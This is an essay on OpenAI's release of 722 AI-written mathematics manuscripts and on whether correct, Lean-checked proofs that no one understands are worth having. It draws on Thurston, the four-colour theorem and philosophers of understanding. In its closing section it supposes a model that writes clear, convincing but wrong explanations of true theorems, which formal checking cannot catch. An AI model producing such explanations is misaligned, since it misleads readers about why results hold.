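On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

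About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may not count the same thing.

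OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. OpenAI says its own audit found the mistake, while Infobae credits outside experts.

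The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors that somebody found in a day, so they don't establish that the error rate is very low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the ones that Lean hasn't checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thinks OpenAI should have announced the checked ones first.

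Other mathematicians objected to the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder and noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

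Many were amazed by the results themselves. One manuscript claims a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a human who had done this would undoubtedly have won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Michael Douglas of Harvard said a new era began on the day of the release.

These reactions mix several complaints. One is that a proof is wrong and needs correcting. Another is that it is badly written, which a good editor may be able to fix. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI has promised better explanations in future. The complaint that matters for comparing the two machines is that even a correct, carefully edited proof might leave readers with no idea why the theorem is true.

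In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher who blogs as aifails describes an AI-written proof of a problem that he had failed to solve when he was younger. He thought the proof was probably correct and found it well written on the surface. But it gave little intuition, and he decided that it would be easier to prove the result himself than to work out what the AI had done.

### The papers that no human has read

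Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the open questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He has complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages posted online by people without much mathematical training, who have an AI write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The article appeared on 3 August, two months before OpenAI released its manuscripts.

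So Bloom's remark isn't a judgment of the 722 manuscripts. Part of his complaint is that these people can't tell whether their proofs are right, and a Lean proof of the right statement would solve that, though it wouldn't give anyone a reason to read the paper. Bloom isn't against AI in mathematics. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), he says that it is helping mathematicians explore "the cathedral of mathematics" more fully.

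### Four colours and ten thousand primes

Mathematicians had a similar argument fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in that map. For each arrangement, the computer showed that any map containing it could be shrunk to a smaller one that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

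Nobody could realistically check all those cases by hand, and some mathematicians distrusted the proof. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof checker called Coq had verified, which removed nearly all of the remaining doubt. It did very little to explain why four colours are enough, because the proof shows that every case on the list works out without giving a short reason why it should.

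William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, had already argued in a 1994 essay that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubt. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Thurston saw the aim of mathematics as advancing human understanding, with proving theorems only one part of that. He mentions people who have just learned to use a computer and print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then find that they didn't really want the list, even though it is a look-up table with no mistakes.

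Thurston had also seen answers alone drive mathematicians away from a subject. Early in his career, he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was solving all the good problems. Thurston believed that plenty were left. He concluded that his papers had been too hard for outsiders to get into, and that other mathematicians had wanted his way of thinking more than his answers.

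Something like this may be happening again. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve more because there is no point once AI can do it. More than two dozen Fields medallists have signed an open letter that, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, warns that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

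### Is it only later theorems that are missing?

Someone who values understanding only for what it leads to can explain much of this. A good proof contains methods that work on other problems, so mathematicians who can't follow it will prove fewer theorems later. Checking a proof in Lean makes its theorem certain but doesn't teach them those methods. On this view, mathematicians miss understanding because it would lead them to more correct answers.

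To separate the two, suppose that a model could also settle every later question with a Lean proof of the right statement. Mathematicians would then have plenty of theorems, but if Thurston is right, they would still be missing most of what they wanted.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, seems to agree. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he responds to a thought experiment about the future of mathematics by saying that his job wouldn't change, because the job is "to try to understand things". But in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he sees a chance that people will lose their expertise in mathematics altogether. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of mathematical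 understanding.

Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics in his spare time, compares it to playing the piano. If you want to play, he argues, you don't hire a machine that plays better than you. The pleasure of doing mathematics, like that of doing a crossword, is a good reason to keep doing it, but it doesn't show that a theorem is worth less when nobody understands it.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

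There is also a good case for accepting these theorems without worrying that nobody understands their proofs. Once a theorem is proved, anyone who needs it can use it. For example, the step towards the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds up, would let a computer find square roots modulo a prime quickly "without coin flipping", according to thezvi. In arithmetic modulo 7, numbers wrap around at 7 as hours do on a clock, so 3 is a square root of 2 because 3 × 3 is 9, which is 2 more than 7.

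The usual method first needs a number that has no square root modulo the prime. About half of the candidates will do, so a program can pick them at random until it finds one. If a theorem guarantees that one of the small numbers will work, the program can try those in order instead. The programmer has to know the theorem's statement, but she doesn't need to understand its proof. In practice she gains little, since random guessing already works well, but whatever she gains doesn't depend on anyone understanding the proof.

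Even a bare answer can help someone who wants to understand. The researcher who didn't want to read the AI's proof of his problem says it still helped to know the answer, because he no longer had to worry about spending months trying to prove something false.

Understanding can also come later, sometimes quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians wrote a companion paper with a simpler version of the proof. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, and within weeks people had substantially improved the original result. Bloom and three others used such techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

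Van Doorn does this on a smaller scale. He takes an idea from a language model, works on it until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. He says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. If someone did this for every AI-written proof, Thurston would have much less reason to object.

But the unit-distance proof was a single result that famous mathematicians were eager to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the 722 manuscripts in his own area, found only seven that seemed relevant to him, and said acceptance would take time. Later in October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists rely on. OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they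 release it.

### Models of skin, proteins and number theory

Scientists face a similar question when they use models they can't follow. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity alone doesn't stop such a model from helping people understand the world. She thinks understanding depends more on how well other evidence supports the link between the model and what it represents. One of her examples is a neural network that identifies skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with disease, so the network can help them understand that connection better.

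Another network seemed to identify people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth might explain the result, but the network may have been responding to beards, make-up or the angle of the camera. Without better evidence for the link, its success explained very little.

The proof assistant Lean can make the link between a proof and its theorem about as strong as possible, but readers may still not understand why the theorem is true. So a strong link doesn't guarantee understanding, even if Sullivan is right that a weak one prevents it.

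*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart 2025) explains practical understanding in terms of skill. On this account, a person has practical understanding of something if she has the skills to use it successfully for her goals in varied conditions, and deserves credit for having acquired those skills. A skill is more than an ability. Someone with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more because of it. A radiologist who has learned to see tumours in X-rays understands something, because she had to practise and has some control over how she examines the images.

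Stuart concludes that current algorithms have abilities but no skills. He mostly relies on the majority view among philosophers that algorithms can't be responsible for anything, and doesn't argue for it at length, so his conclusion won't persuade anyone who rejects that view. A buyer also can't use his conclusion to judge performance, since an algorithm might outdo every radiologist and still lack understanding in his sense.

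He does think algorithms can add to our understanding, as tools or as something like collaborators. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, can have some practical understanding of how proteins fold, because its members have the skill to use the predictions.

Stuart's account fits Liam Price fairly well. Price left university before finishing his degree and has used chatbots to solve several of Erdős's problems. He gets a solution from one chatbot, asks a fresh copy to check it, and repeats this until the solution seems to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results. Price is skilled, but mostly at using chatbots. Van Doorn, who rewrites the proofs until he can follow them, also gains some skill with numbers.

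### What a machine that understood would add

Suppose two models prove the same theorems, and Lean accepts every proof. One model understands the mathematics, while the other tries enormous numbers of steps until something works. Their proofs are equally correct, so if the first model is worth more, it must be for some other reason.

A model that understood its proofs might explain them better. If it grasped which idea made a proof work, it could begin with that idea and pass quickly over the routine parts. A model without that understanding might learn to write good explanations by imitating ones that readers liked. But Lean can't check an explanation as it checks a proof, so a reader could be given a true theorem with a clear, convincing and wrong explanation of why it is true. A model that understood the proof would plausibly mislead its readers less often.

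The first model might also choose better problems. Lean would accept proofs of infinitely many theorems, but nearly all of them are as trivial as 4,127 + 1 = 4,128. Mathematicians who understand a subject can usually tell which questions are worth asking, and a model that could do this would save them a lot of reading. But they would judge the model by its choices, so one that chose equally well without understanding would be just as useful.

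Both of these benefits depend on people. A benefit that doesn't would have to remain even if everyone lost interest in mathematics and the two models carried on, storing proofs that nobody would ever read. If understanding has final value even in a machine, the first model would still be producing something worthwhile, and the second might not be. Thurston's essay can't support the claim that machine understanding has final value, because he was writing about human understanding, and a checked proof isn't evidence for that claim either.

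Thurston's own history suggests that mathematicians need a source that can teach what it understands. He understood foliations as well as anyone alive, and people still left the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought about them, and that field grew. A machine that understood everything but could pass none of it on would leave mathematicians nearly as badly off as one that understood nothing.
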